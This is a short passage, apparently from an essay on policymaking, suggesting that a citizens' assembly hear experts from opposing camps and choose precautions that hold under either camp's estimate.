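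A citizens' assembly could divide the work in a similar way. Experts from both camps would explain their estimates, and the members would decide what they wanted the government to do under each estimate. If they chose the same precautions either way, the government could adopt them without waiting for the experts to agree.
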